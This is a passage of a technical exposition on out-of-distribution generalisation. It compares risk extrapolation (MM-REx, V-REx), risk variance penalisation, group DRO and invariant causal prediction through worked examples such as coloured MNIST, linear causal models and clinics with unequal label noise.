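$$(1-\lambda_{\min})\times 20\%+\lambda_{\min}\times 10\%=20\%-10\%\times\lambda_{\min},$$

and for the shape rule it is 25% whatever the value of $\lambda_{\min}$. MM-REx therefore switches to shape once $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −0.5. At −0.5, the most distant domain on the side of weaker colour has weights 1.5 and −0.5, and colour agrees with the label there 1.5 × 80 − 0.5 × 90 = 75% of the time. This is the break-even point, because shape also agrees with the label 75% of the time. The designer does not have to foresee the reversal of colour at test. It is enough to guard against a domain slightly beyond the first one, and the resulting predictor then happens to be safe much further out.

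Extending the perturbation set to include the test domain requires $\lambda_{\min}=-7$. The set would also include the opposite extreme, with weights −7 and 8, where colour agrees with the label 160% of the time and the colour rule has an error of −60%. This impossible domain does not affect the choice between colour and shape, because MM-REx uses only the largest weighted sum.

Networks trained by Krueger and colleagues behaved much as this arithmetic predicts. Group DRO reached 88.9% accuracy in training and 22.3% at test, while MM-REx reached 72.4% and 66.1%. Some results in that comparison came from tuning on the test domain, so the difference between the methods is more informative than the exact figures.

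### An example with covariate shift

In coloured MNIST the dependence of the target on the input changes. The argument also covers changes in the inputs alone, for which Krueger and colleagues give an example with two types of input, CHEAP and COSTLY. The model has to name the type but cannot tell the two apart, which represents a model with too little capacity or data. All it can do is guess CHEAP with some probability $p$. Calling a CHEAP input COSTLY incurs a loss of 2, and calling a COSTLY input CHEAP incurs a loss of 4. If a share $q$ of the inputs is COSTLY, the risk is

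$$R_q(p)=2(1-p)(1-q)+4pq .$$

(Their text describes $p$ as the probability of predicting COSTLY, but their formula is correct only if it is the probability of predicting CHEAP.)

Suppose half of the inputs are COSTLY in one training domain and 70% in the other. The risks are then $1+p$ and $0.6+2.2p$. Both increase with $p$, so ERM and group DRO both give $p=0$, a model that always answers COSTLY. The risks are equal only at $p=\tfrac13$.

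| Rule | Risk at q = 0.5 | Risk at q = 0.7 | Risk at q = 0 | Risk at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer COSTLY | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2 | 0 |
| Answer CHEAP one time in three | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |

With $p=\tfrac13$, the terms in $q$ cancel and the risk is 4/3 for every mix of inputs. No other value of $p$ gives a lower worst-case risk over all possible mixes. Equalising the risks finds this value from any two training domains with different mixes, whereas group DRO finds it only if COSTLY inputs make up less than a third of one domain and more than a third of the other.

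This protection raises the risk by a third in one training domain and more than doubles it in the other. It reduces risk only if the share of COSTLY inputs falls below one third, and that share was at least one half in training. If the share rises, the rule that always answers COSTLY does even better than before. Equal risk is the right choice here for someone who thinks any mix is possible and wants to limit the worst outcome, but the group DRO solution is better for someone who expects new domains to resemble the old ones.

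### Absolute gaps, squared gaps and standard deviations

MM-REx, V-REx and risk variance penalisation (RVP) all add a measure of spread to the average risk. With two training domains, the distance from the mean to the largest risk is half the gap between the risks, so MM-REx is

$$R_{\text{MM}}=\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}+\frac{1-2\lambda_{\min}}{2}\,|R_1-R_2| .$$

With two training domains, MM-REx and V-REx differ only in that MM-REx penalises the absolute difference between the risks and V-REx penalises its square. With more than two, penalising absolute differences is no longer equivalent to MM-REx, because it weights each risk by its rank, while MM-REx gives every risk except the largest the same weight.

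Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, point out that Krueger and colleagues did not derive V-REx from a worst case. They propose RVP, which replaces the variance with its square root, the standard deviation $s$:

$$R_{\text{RVP}}=\bar R+\kappa\, s,\qquad s=\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)} .$$

Here $\kappa\ge 0$ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows where each method switches from using colour to using shape in coloured MNIST when the risks are error rates between 0 and 1.

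| Method | Objective | Prefers shape when |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Largest risk | Never |
| MM-REx | Mean + (1 − mλ_min) × (largest risk − mean) | λ_min is below −0.5 |
| RVP | Mean + κ × standard deviation | κ is above 2 |
| V-REx | Sum + β × variance | β is above 80 |

The threshold for V-REx is large partly because of its units. A standard deviation has the same units as a risk, so multiplying every loss by 100 leaves the thresholds for $\kappa$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ unchanged. A variance has squared units, so the same scaling lowers the threshold for $\beta$ from 80 to 0.8. A value of $\beta$ that works with one loss function is therefore a poor guide to the right value for another.

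The choice between variance and standard deviation also affects how close to equal the risks become. A small change in the predictor alters the V-REx objective, divided by $m$, as it would alter the RVP objective with

$$\kappa=\frac{2\beta s}{m}.$$

As the risks become more alike, $s$ falls and the penalty in V-REx weakens. In the CHEAP and COSTLY example, RVP reaches $p=\tfrac13$ as soon as $\kappa$ exceeds 8/3. V-REx with $\beta=100$ stops at about $p=0.29$, where the risks still differ by about 0.05. Its worst-case risk over all mixes is 1.42, compared with 1.33 for RVP, and falls to 1.33 only as $\beta$ goes to infinity.

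The variance penalty weakens gradually as the risks become equal, which may help in training. With two domains, the gradients of MM-REx and of the standard deviation change abruptly where the risks are equal, because the domain with the larger risk switches at that point, while the V-REx gradient changes smoothly. Krueger and colleagues suspect that this is why V-REx trained more stably and did better than MM-REx on coloured MNIST.

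### Whether RVP and MM-REx are equivalent

Xie and colleagues connect RVP to a worst case by limiting the weights in a different way. Instead of setting a lower limit for each weight, one can require the whole list of weights to stay close to equal weighting. Since the weights sum to 1, any weighted sum of risks splits into the mean and a deviation:

$$\sum_e\lambda_e R_e=\bar R+\sum_e\Big(\lambda_e-\frac1m\Big)\big(R_e-\bar R\big).$$

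By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second term is at most the distance of the weights from equal weighting times $\sqrt m\,s$. If that distance may be at most $r$, then

$$\sum_e\lambda_e R_e\;\le\;\bar R+r\sqrt m\;s .$$

This is their Proposition 1. The bound still holds if the weights must also stay above some lower limit. It becomes an equality when the weights differ from $1/m$ in proportion to each risk's deviation from the mean, provided the lower limit allows such weights. Without a lower limit, RVP with $\kappa=r\sqrt m$ therefore equals the worst-case risk over a ball of weights, whereas MM-REx uses an enlarged triangle (or its equivalent for more domains). If $r$ is large enough, the ball includes negative weights, so RVP can also extrapolate.

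Their Proposition 2 places the MM-REx objective between two RVP objectives:

$$\bar R+\kappa_- s\;\le\;R_{\text{MM}}\;\le\;\bar R+\kappa_+ s,$$

with

$$\kappa_+=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\sqrt{m-1},\qquad \kappa_-=\frac{(1-m\lambda_{\min})\,s}{\sqrt2\,(\bar R-R_{\min})},$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the smallest training risk. The upper bound comes from a ball just large enough to contain the enlarged triangle, and the lower bound from a ball that reaches its worst case inside the triangle. For a given predictor, some $\kappa$ between the two makes the objectives equal. Xie and colleagues conclude that tuning $\kappa$ is equivalent to tuning $\lambda_{\min}$, and so that RVP is equivalent to MM-REx.

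With two training domains the conclusion is correct. The distance from the mean to the largest risk always equals the standard deviation, so the objectives are identical when $\kappa=1-2\lambda_{\min}$. In coloured MNIST, the thresholds of −0.5 for $\lambda_{\min}$ and 2 for $\kappa$ match in this way. With more domains, the matching value is

$$\kappa^*=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\,\frac{R_{\max}-\bar R}{s},$$

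which depends on the predictor. The fraction is largest, at $\sqrt{m-1}$, when one risk is high and the others are equal, and smallest, at $1/\sqrt{m-1}$, when one risk is low and the others are equal. The matching $\kappa$ can therefore vary by a factor of 2 with three domains and 4 with five. Two predictors with the same mean risk show what this does to the choice between them.

| Predictor | Risks | Mean | Largest risk − mean | Standard deviation |
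|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31, 0.31, 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.127 |
| B | 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.141 |

RVP ranks A above B for every positive $\kappa$, as does V-REx for every positive $\beta$. Group DRO and MM-REx rank B above A at every setting, including all negative values of $\lambda_{\min}$.

Xie and colleagues also prove a version that holds for all predictors at once with high probability. But it covers only weights that satisfy both the lower limit for each weight and the limit on the total distance. These weights are only part of the set that MM-REx uses, so the result gives a lower bound on the MM-REx objective and does not show that the two methods select the same predictor. The two methods do agree as the penalties become infinitely strong, when both require exactly equal risks.

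The difference between these methods matters most when one hospital's risk is far from the others'. MM-REx puts more weight than RVP on a hospital with much higher risk. When one hospital's risk is much lower, RVP and V-REx penalise the gap more heavily than MM-REx does, so they are more likely to raise that risk. Whether this helps depends on why the risk is low there.

### From the variance to the largest risk

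The same inequality limits how bad the worst training domain can be when only the mean and the variance are known. Putting all the weight on one of $K$ domains is a choice of weights at distance $\sqrt{(K-1)/K}$ from equal weighting, so

$$R_{\max}\;\le\;\bar R+\sqrt{K-1}\;s .$$

With two domains, the highest risk equals the mean plus one standard deviation. If five domains have a mean risk of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, no domain's risk can exceed 0.40. A low mean and a low variance therefore guarantee a low worst training risk, although group DRO minimises that risk more directly.

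In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the bound to data without domain labels. Their method first trains a classifier briefly with a standard procedure. It then measures how much closer each example's representation is to the average of its own class than to that of the other class, and splits the training data at the median. Examples that contradict a shortcut, such as a water bird photographed on land, tend to fall in the lower half. Further training treats the two halves as domains and uses penalties that include the variance of their risks.

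The bound applies to the two halves, while the aim is to protect the true groups, such as water birds on land. To connect them, Wang, Li and colleagues assume that each true group's distribution is close to that of one of the halves. They measure closeness by total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If this distance is at most $\rho$ for every group, and losses lie between 0 and $B$, then

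$$R_{\text{worst group}}\;\le\;\bar R+\sqrt{K-1}\;s+B\rho .$$

They do not estimate $\rho$, but it appears to be large from the figures they report. Shortcut-contradicting examples made up 68% of the lower half and 1% of the upper half. With two classes and one two-valued shortcut, these examples form two groups, one in each class, and the smaller group can make up at most 34% of either half. Its distribution is therefore at a total variation distance of at least 0.66 from that of either half. For error rates, $B$ is 1, so the bound allows an error of 66% or more on the worst group even when the classifier makes no mistakes on either half.

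## When equal risks identify the causal predictor

Equal training risks help on new domains only if they rule out predictors that use spurious features. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues prove that this happens when the training domains differ in certain ways. The only predictor with equal risks is then the causal one, which uses only the direct causes of the target.

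### Causal models and interventions

A structural causal model gives each variable a mechanism, a rule that computes its value from its direct causes and a noise term of its own. The noise terms are independent, and no variable can cause itself through a chain of others. An intervention changes the mechanisms of one or more variables and leaves the rest alone. The simplest kind, $do(X=x)$, cuts a variable off from its causes and sets it to the constant $x$. Suppose that exposure to dust, $X_1$, causes lung damage, $Y$, which in turn causes breathlessness, $X_2$:

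$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=Y+N_2 .$$

Each noise term has mean 0 and variance 1. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) contains an example of the same form. Entering the same breathlessness score $x$ for every patient at a clinic corresponds to $do(X_2=x)$.

With no intervention, the best predictor of lung damage is the average of $X_1$ and $X_2$, which has a squared-error risk of 0.5. At the clinic with the constant score, $X_2$ carries no information about $Y$, so $X_2$ is a spurious feature. The causal predictor outputs $X_1$ and has error $N_Y$, so its risk is 1 everywhere.

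Krueger and colleagues make three assumptions:

1. The inputs include every direct cause of the target.
2. The domains are interventions on the inputs, so the mechanism of the target never changes.
3. The noise in the target is equally large for all inputs, a property known as homoskedasticity.

The third assumption guarantees that the causal predictor has equal risks across domains. If some patients' outcomes were harder to predict than others', a clinic with more of those patients would have a higher risk even under the causal predictor, and requiring equal risks would rule that predictor out. The same happens when the amount of noise in the target varies by domain.

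The theorems also put the method's two aims in a strict order. A predictor must first have exactly equal risks across the training domains, and then have the lowest risk among all predictors that meet that condition.

### Three interventions on each input

Theorem 1 applies to linear models with squared error. If the domains include interventions $do(X_j=x)$ with three different values of $x$ for every input $X_j$, then a linear predictor that satisfies the two aims has the causal coefficients. The proof is by contradiction.

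1. Let $\gamma_i$ be the true coefficient of $X_i$ in the mechanism of $Y$ (zero if $X_i$ is not a direct cause), let $b_i$ be the predictor's coefficient, and let $\alpha_i=\gamma_i-b_i$. The prediction error is then $\sum_i\alpha_iX_i+N_Y$.
2. Suppose that some coefficients are wrong. Among the inputs with wrong coefficients, pick one, $X_j$, that does not cause any of the others, even indirectly. Such an input exists because the model has no causal loops.
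3. Write $S=\sum_{i\ne j}\alpha_iX_i+N_Y$ for the rest of the error. Setting $X_j$ by hand affects only variables that it causes, and none of those appear in $S$. The distribution of $S$ is therefore the same for every $x$.
4. Under $do(X_j=x)$, the risk is

$$R(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_jx+S)^2\big]=\alpha_j^2x^2+2\alpha_j\,\mathbb{E}[S]\,x+\mathbb{E}[S^2].$$

5. If all the domains have the same risk $r$, every value of $x$ used must solve $R(x)=r$. Since $\alpha_j$ is not zero, this is a quadratic equation with at most two solutions, so three different values cannot all solve it. No coefficient can therefore be wrong.

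The argument depends only on the risks being equal, not on how large they are. It requires three domains for each input, so a model with 20 inputs needs 60 domains, each with a single input held fixed.

The lung example shows why two values are not enough. Suppose there are five training domains: one without intervention, two with $X_1$ set to 1 and −1, and two with $X_2$ set to 1 and −1. The last two columns give the risks under a further intervention on each input.

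| Predictor | No intervention, or X₁ = ±1 | X₂ = ±1 | X₁ = 2 | X₂ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum: X₁ + X₂ | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Constant: 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| ERM: 0.80 X₁ + 0.33 X₂ | 0.58 | 1.14 | 0.63 | 1.46 |

The predictor $X_1+X_2$ is badly wrong because it adds breathlessness to the exposure that led to it, yet its risk is 2 in all five training domains. With no intervention, its error is $-X_1-N_2$, which has variance 2. With $X_2$ set to $x$, its error is $N_Y-x$ and its risk is $1+x^2$, which is 2 when $x$ is 1 or −1. Setting $X_2$ to 2 reveals the flaw by raising the risk to 5.

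Compared with ERM, the causal predictor raises the lowest training risk from 0.58 to 1 and lowers the highest from 1.14 to 1. This makes the average training risk worse but helps if new domains are more extreme. With $X_2$ set to 10, the ERM predictor has a risk of 11.7, while the causal predictor still has a risk of 1. Group DRO would also choose the causal predictor here, because the training interventions are severe enough that no other linear predictor has a risk as low as 1 both when $X_2$ is set to 1 and when it is set to −1.

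### Comparing whole error distributions

Theorem 1 adapts a proof from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), *Causal inference using invariant prediction*. Their method, invariant causal prediction, assumes that for some set of inputs and some coefficients, the prediction error has the same distribution in every domain and is independent of those inputs. It tests every subset of the inputs for this property and returns the inputs common to all the subsets it could not reject. With tests at the 5% level, there is at least a 95% chance that every input it returns is a true cause.

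This requirement is stronger than equal risk, so it needs fewer interventions. Peters and colleagues show that in a linear model with Gaussian noise, a domain without interventions and one $do$ intervention on each input are enough, provided that each intervention sets its input to a value other than its usual mean. Step 4 of the proof above shows why. The mean error under $do(X_j=x)$ is $\alpha_jx+\mathbb{E}[S]$, a straight line in $x$ that takes any given value only once, whereas the risk is a parabola and can take the same value twice.

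In the lung example, the errors of $X_1+X_2$ have mean 0 and variance 2 without intervention, and mean −1 and variance 1 when $X_2$ is set to 1. The risk is the squared mean plus the variance, which is 2 in both cases, so comparing risks doesn't detect the difference, although comparing means would.

Searching over subsets of inputs takes a lot of computation. There are more than 33 million subsets of 25 inputs, and Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* that methods using this kind of search took over half an hour at that size. A penalty on risks avoids the search and can train a neural network, which is why Krueger and colleagues accept the weaker requirement.

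### Every possible intervention

Theorem 2 drops the linearity assumption, so the causal model and the predictor may take any form. The predictor now outputs a probability distribution over the target. The loss must be a strictly proper scoring rule, such as log loss, which means that only the true distribution minimises the expected loss. The domains are all possible interventions on the inputs. Under these conditions, a predictor that satisfies the two aims gives exactly the distribution that the target's mechanism produces for every input.

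The first part of the proof is that the causal predictor has the same risk in every domain. By the third assumption, its expected loss is the same at every input, so its risk does not depend on which inputs a domain contains. The second part is that any other predictor with equal risks across domains has a higher risk. Such a predictor differs from the causal one at some input $x$, and one of the domains sets all the inputs to $x$. Its risk is higher than the causal predictor's in that domain because the loss is strictly proper. Since each predictor has the same risk in every domain, the difference between them is also the same in every domain.

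This generality requires a separate domain for every possible input, which means uncountably many if the inputs are continuous. Nobody could collect such data, and Krueger and colleagues offer the theorem only as insight into how their principle relates to causes. That insight is limited, because minimising the largest risk over the same domains would also give the causal predictor. Any other predictor has a higher risk than the causal predictor in at least one domain. The theorem does distinguish equal risk from ERM, whose solution depends on how much data comes from each domain. If nearly all the data came from the two training domains of coloured MNIST, ERM would still learn the colour rule.

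### Equal risks that are not low

The constant predictor in the table has equal risks in all five training domains without using any input. A constant can even pass the stricter test of invariant causal prediction. Peters and colleagues give an example in which both inputs are causes of the target:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad X_2=-X_1+N_2,\qquad Y=X_1+X_2+N_Y .$$

The three domains are one without intervention, one with $X_1$ set to 0 and one with $X_2$ set to 0. In the first two, $Y$ equals $N_2+N_Y$, and in the third it equals $N_1+N_Y$. If $N_1$ and $N_2$ have the same distribution, then $Y$ has the same distribution in all three domains, and so do the errors of a constant prediction. Invariant causal prediction therefore cannot reject the empty set of inputs, and it returns no causes.

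That is a sensible answer for a method with a guarantee against naming false causes, but it is useless for prediction. Comparing the sizes of the risks identifies the causal predictor. If all the noise terms have variance 1, the causal predictor has a risk of 1 in every domain, while the constant has a risk of 2.

A constant predictor can satisfy equal risk alone even more easily. Suppose a second domain multiplies the noise in a cause by 0 half of the time and by $\sqrt2$ the rest of the time. This changes the distribution of the constant's errors but not the variance of the target, so the constant has the same risk in both domains.

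Xie and colleagues tested what happens when a network has to reach equal risks at a level chosen in advance. Their "elastic learning" objective on coloured MNIST is

$$\sum_e R_e^2-c\sum_e R_e ,$$

which is lowest when every training risk equals $c/2$. In one run, they used the two training domains of the original task. The target level was 0.5 for the first 100 epochs and 5,000 after that. They then tested the network on nine domains where colour disagreed with the label between 10% and 90% of the time.

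The best accuracy on each test domain was almost the same as in a second version of the task, in which a random half of the labels were flipped so that shape carried no information. The network evidently did not use shape. It predicted the label that matched the colour at epoch 100 and the opposite label at epoch 200.

The training risks were probably not exactly equal, which weakens the experiment as a test of equality. Under log loss, the lowest equal risk is the shape predictor's 0.562, so a network cannot reach a risk of 0.5 in both training domains without memorising the training labels. A network that uses only colour, with moderate confidence, can get close, with risks of about 0.46 and 0.54. At the target of 5,000, exact equality was possible, for instance by confidently reversing the shape rule. The network reversed the colour rule instead, presumably because this raised its loss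 fastest.

Many predictors have nearly equal risks across the training domains at a given level of risk, and training converges to whichever is easiest to reach. Equal risks identify the shape rule only when training also lowers the risks.

### Softer interventions and fewer domains

Real domains more often shift an input's average or make it noisier than fix it at a constant, and later work shows that such changes can identify the causal predictor with fewer domains. Eastwood and colleagues consider interventions that add a constant $z$ to one input. Suppose that all variables have mean 0 without intervention, and let $X_j$ again be an input that has a wrong coefficient and does not cause any other such input. The shift then adds $\alpha_jz$ to every error and raises the risk by $\alpha_j^2z^2$. The risks can be equal only if $\alpha_j$ is zero, so one unshifted domain and one shifted domain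 per input are enough. If the risk is also minimised, only the effects of the target need a shift. The other inputs need only vary independently of one another to some degree, as in ordinary regression.

Eastwood and colleagues also argue that, when the predictor has the lowest equal risk, one $do$ intervention per input is enough, where Theorem 1 needs three. This is true if the target has only one effect among the inputs, but it can fail with several, because their derivation leaves out the correlation between the target's noise and the effects not intervened on. Suppose that $Y$ is pure noise with variance 1 and has two effects, $X_2=Y+N_2$ and $X_3=Y+N_3$, whose noise terms also have variance 1. The predictor $\tfrac{8}{15}(X_2+X_3)$ has a risk of 0.573 without intervention, with $X_2$ set to 0.5 and with $X_3$ set to 0.5. The causal predictor, which always predicts 0, has a risk of 1.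 Their general theorem still holds, because it directly assumes that no such predictor exists.

Wang, Hu and colleagues give the sharpest condition, for domains that add random disturbances to the inputs of a linear model. They show that the risk of a predictor with coefficients $b$ has the form

$$R_e(b)=\sigma^2+2h^{\top}v+v^{\top}(H+\Delta_e)\,v ,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the target's noise, $v$ is a vector that is zero only for the causal predictor, and the matrix $\Delta_e$ describes the size of the disturbances in domain $e$. The vector $h$ and the matrix $H$ are the same in every domain. The difference in risk between two domains is therefore $v^{\top}(\Delta_1-\Delta_2)v$. If the disturbances are larger in the first domain than in the second in every direction, this difference is positive unless $v$ is zero, so only the causal predictor has equal risks. Two domains can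 be enough, however many inputs there are, and some hidden common causes of the inputs and the target are allowed.

The condition can also hold on average, with a weighted average of the disturbances in some domains exceeding a weighted average in others. Wang, Hu and colleagues prove that this averaged condition is necessary as well as sufficient when each domain disturbs at most one input. In their counterexample, three domains each disturb a different one of three inputs by the same amount, and several predictors have equal risks as a result.

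A version with two inputs shows how badly this can go. In the lung example, suppose that one domain doubles the variance of $N_1$ and another doubles the variance of $N_2$. The predictor $X_1+\tfrac14X_2$ has the error

$$\tfrac34N_Y-\tfrac14N_1-\tfrac14N_2 .$$

Its risk depends only on the total variance of $N_1$ and $N_2$, which is 3 in both domains, so the risk is 0.75 in both. The causal predictor has a risk of 1. Minimising risk does not help to select the causal predictor here, because a predictor that uses the spurious feature has equal risks across the domains, and they are lower than the causal predictor's.

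Adding a domain without disturbances restores the condition. The risk of $X_1+\tfrac14X_2$ there is 0.69, and the causal predictor is again the only one with equal risks. Wang, Hu and colleagues use the same objective as MM-REx. Finding the best predictor for such objectives is NP-hard in general, but they prove that under their condition, gradient methods approach the causal coefficients as $\lambda_{\min}$ becomes more negative. It has to be more negative when the disturbances differ less between domains. With the three domains here, MM-REx ranks the causal predictor above $X_1+\tfrac14X_2$ only when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below −4, and V-REx does so only when $\beta$ is above 936.

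## Domains with different amounts of noise

The proofs that equal risks identify the causal predictor assume that the target is equally noisy in every domain. Real data often violates this assumption. One hospital may confirm each diagnosis with a biopsy while another relies on a single doctor's opinion, so the second hospital's labels contain more mistakes. No model can predict those mistakes, so even the best possible predictor has a higher risk at the second hospital.

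A predictor's risk on a domain has two parts:

$$R_e(f)=R_e^*+\Delta_e(f),\qquad R_e^*=\min_g R_e(g).$$

The first part, $R_e^*$, is the lowest risk that any available model achieves on domain $e$. If the models are flexible enough, $R_e^*$ equals the irreducible risk, which comes from noise in the target. Under squared error, this is the average variance of the target given the input. The second part, $\Delta_e(f)$, is the non-negative excess risk, which some papers call regret.

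If a predictor has equal risks on two domains, then

$$\Delta_1(f)-\Delta_2(f)=R_2^*-R_1^* .$$

If the lowest achievable error rate is 2% at the first hospital and 12% at the second, any classifier with equal error rates at both must have an error rate of at least 12%. At the first hospital, that is at least 10 percentage points higher than necessary.

### A clean clinic and a noisy one

Two clinics predict a target $Y$ from a measurement $X$, and at both of them $Y$ equals $X$ plus noise. At clinic A, the noise is zero and $X$ has variance 5. At clinic B, the noise has variance 1 and so does $X$. A model that predicts $cX$ has the risks

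$$R_A=5(1-c)^2,\qquad R_B=(1-c)^2+1 .$$

The best value at both clinics is $c=1$. The table shows what V-REx selects instead at different values of $\beta$.

| β | c | Risk at clinic A | Risk at clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.875 | 1.175 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Clinic B's risk cannot fall below 1, so the gap can close only if clinic A's risk rises. Shrinking the predictions narrows the gap because it adds five times as much risk at clinic A as at clinic B. With an infinite penalty, the model halves every prediction, so clinic A's predictions are no longer perfect and clinic B's get worse too.

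The penalty does damage only if changing the predictor can raise one clinic's risk more than the other's. If $X$ had the same distribution at both clinics, the gap between their risks would be exactly 1 for every predictor, and the penalty would not affect which predictor is chosen. Group DRO, which minimises the largest risk, keeps $c=1$ in this example because the noisy clinic's risk is also lowest at that value.

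Unequal noise can also stop V-REx from rejecting a spurious feature. In coloured MNIST, the shape rule has equal errors in the two training domains only because 25% of the labels are flipped in each. If only 15% were flipped in the second domain, the shape rule's errors would be 25% and 15%, with the same 10-point gap as the colour rule's 20% and 10%. The colour rule would then have the same variance and a lower sum of errors, so its V-REx objective would be lower at every $\beta$.

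### Noise in the cause, the target and the effect

An appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* works out which predictor equal risks select when different parts of a system become noisier. The model has one cause, one target and one effect:

$$X_1=N_1,\qquad Y=w_1X_1+N_Y,\qquad X_2=w_2Y+N_2 .$$

The three noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variances $\sigma_1^2$, $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The predictor is $aX_1+bX_2$. Substituting the equations into its error gives

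$$aX_1+bX_2-Y=\big(a+w_1(bw_2-1)\big)N_1+(bw_2-1)N_Y+bN_2 ,$$

and because the noise terms are independent, the risk under squared error is

$$R=\big(a+w_1(bw_2-1)\big)^2\sigma_1^2+(bw_2-1)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_2^2 .$$

If only one of the variances differs between domains, the risks are equal only when that variance has a coefficient of zero.

If only the effect's noise $\sigma_2^2$ varies, then $b$ must be 0, and the risk is lowest at $a=w_1$, which gives the causal predictor. If only the target's noise $\sigma_Y^2$ varies, then $b$ must be $1/w_2$, and the risk is lowest at $a=0$, which gives the anti-causal predictor that uses only the effect.

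*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* extends the list to other combinations for $w_1=w_2=1$. Where several variances change, the table applies to cases in which they rise and fall together.

| Noise that varies | Predictor with the lowest equal risks |
|---|---|
| Effect | Causal: X₁ |
| Cause and effect | Causal: X₁ |
| Target | Anti-causal: X₂ |
| Cause and target | Anti-causal: X₂ |
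| Target and effect | None has equal risks |
| All three | None has equal risks |
| Cause | A weighted average of X₁ and X₂ |

The last row differs from the thesis, which gives the causal predictor when $\sigma_Y<\sigma_2$ and the anti-causal one when $\sigma_Y>\sigma_2$. In this case, equal risks require only $a+b=1$. The remaining risk, $(1-b)^2\sigma_Y^2+b^2\sigma_2^2$, is lowest at $b=\sigma_Y^2/(\sigma_Y^2+\sigma_2^2)$, between the causal and anti-causal predictors. ERM selects the same predictor, so the penalty has no effect.

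In the example of dust exposure ($X_1$), lung damage ($Y$) and breathlessness ($X_2$), suppose the target's noise has variance 1 at one clinic and 4 at another, while the other two noise terms have variance 1 at both. The last two columns show clinics where one variance is much larger and the others are 1.

| Predictor | Training clinic 1 | Training clinic 2 | New clinic, effect's noise 10 | New clinic, target's noise 100 |
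|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal: X₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 100 |
| ERM: 0.29 X₁ + 0.71 X₂ | 0.59 | 0.84 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Equal risks: X₂ | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |

The predictor with equal risks is worse than ERM at both training clinics, and it does worst of all where breathlessness becomes a less reliable sign. But the training clinics differed in the target's noise, and the predictor does protect against further increases in that noise, as the argument from extrapolation promises. Equal risks don't identify causes or protect against changes in the effect.

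### The experiments with linear models

Krueger and colleagues tested this by comparing risk extrapolation (REx) with invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on simulated data from Arjovsky and colleagues. The data include ten causes and ten effects of the target, with 1,000 examples from each of three training domains. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated weights on causes and on effects. The true weights on effects are zero.

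| What varies | Weights | IRM | REx | REx after subtracting the target's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect's noise | Causes | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.816 |
| | Effects | 0.001 | 0.008 | 1.417 |
| Effect's noise, with a hidden common cause | Causes | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.915 |
| | Effects | 0.006 | 0.004 | 1.113 |
| Target's noise | Causes | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.771 |
| | Effects | 0.103 | 19.152 | 1.036 |

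When the effect's noise varies, REx does about as well as IRM, even with a hidden common cause. When the target's noise varies (the setting labelled FEU), REx's error on the effects' weights is 19.15, compared with 0.10 for IRM. The error may be so large because the anti-causal weight in the derivation is $1/w_2$, which grows without limit as $w_2$ approaches zero, and the simulation draws its weights at random.

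Other runs mixed the causes and effects together before the model received them. There the reported error on the effects' weights was 0.000 for every method, so it does not help to compare them. With varying target noise, the error on the causes' weights was 7.76 for REx and 0.04 for IRM. (The text of Arjovsky and colleagues swaps the definitions of the two noise settings. The definitions here follow Krueger and colleagues.)

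IRM tolerates different amounts of noise across domains because it requires only the average target, given its causes, to stay the same. REx also requires the spread around that average to stay the same. Krueger and colleagues do not consider it too restrictive to rule out changes to the target's mechanism. This seems reasonable when one process produces all the labels, but less so when the domains are hospitals whose doctors make labelling mistakes at different rates.

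### Two repairs and where they fail

Krueger and colleagues tried to correct for the noise by subtracting the variance of the target, $\operatorname{Var}(Y_e)$, from each domain's risk. As the last column of the table shows, this reduced the error on the effects' weights when the target's noise varied, but raised the error on the causes' weights. It also made REx fail in the settings where it had worked.

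The linear model shows why subtracting the target's variance from the risk does damage. With $w_1=w_2=1$, the causal predictor has risk $\sigma_Y^2$ and the target has variance $\sigma_1^2+\sigma_Y^2$. The subtraction removes the target's noise but leaves $-\sigma_1^2$, the negative of the cause's variance. In the example that the simulations build on, this variance also changes between domains, so the causal predictor no longer has equal adjusted risks.

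One can instead look for predictors whose adjusted risks are equal across domains. Suppose that the cause and the effect both have noise variances of 0.04, 4 and 25 in the three domains, while the target's noise variance stays at 1. Among the predictors with equal adjusted risks, the anti-causal one has the lowest risk. Its unadjusted risks are 0.04, 4 and 25, whereas the causal predictor has a risk of 1 in every domain.

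In *Invariant Correlation of Representation with Label*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2024) propose penalising the variance of the covariance between the prediction and the target (which they call a correlation), instead of the variance of the risk. Noise that is independent of the target does not change this covariance. They test their method on the two-bit version of coloured MNIST, adding a different amount of random noise to the inputs in each domain. They report that V-REx with an infinitely strong penalty converges to a model that always outputs zero, with a loss of 0.50. Their method keeps only the shape feature and has a loss of 0.1805, the lowest possible for a model that uses only shape.

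This collapse is probably a failure of optimisation, because a model can have equal risks across domains without collapsing. In the same example, the model that outputs 0.65 times the shape feature plus 0.125 times the colour feature has a risk of about 0.178 in both noisy training domains, far below the zero model's 0.50. It should therefore score better than the zero model under V-REx, although it still puts some weight on colour.

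The covariance penalty also has a blind spot. In the linear model with $w_1=w_2=1$, the covariance between prediction and target is

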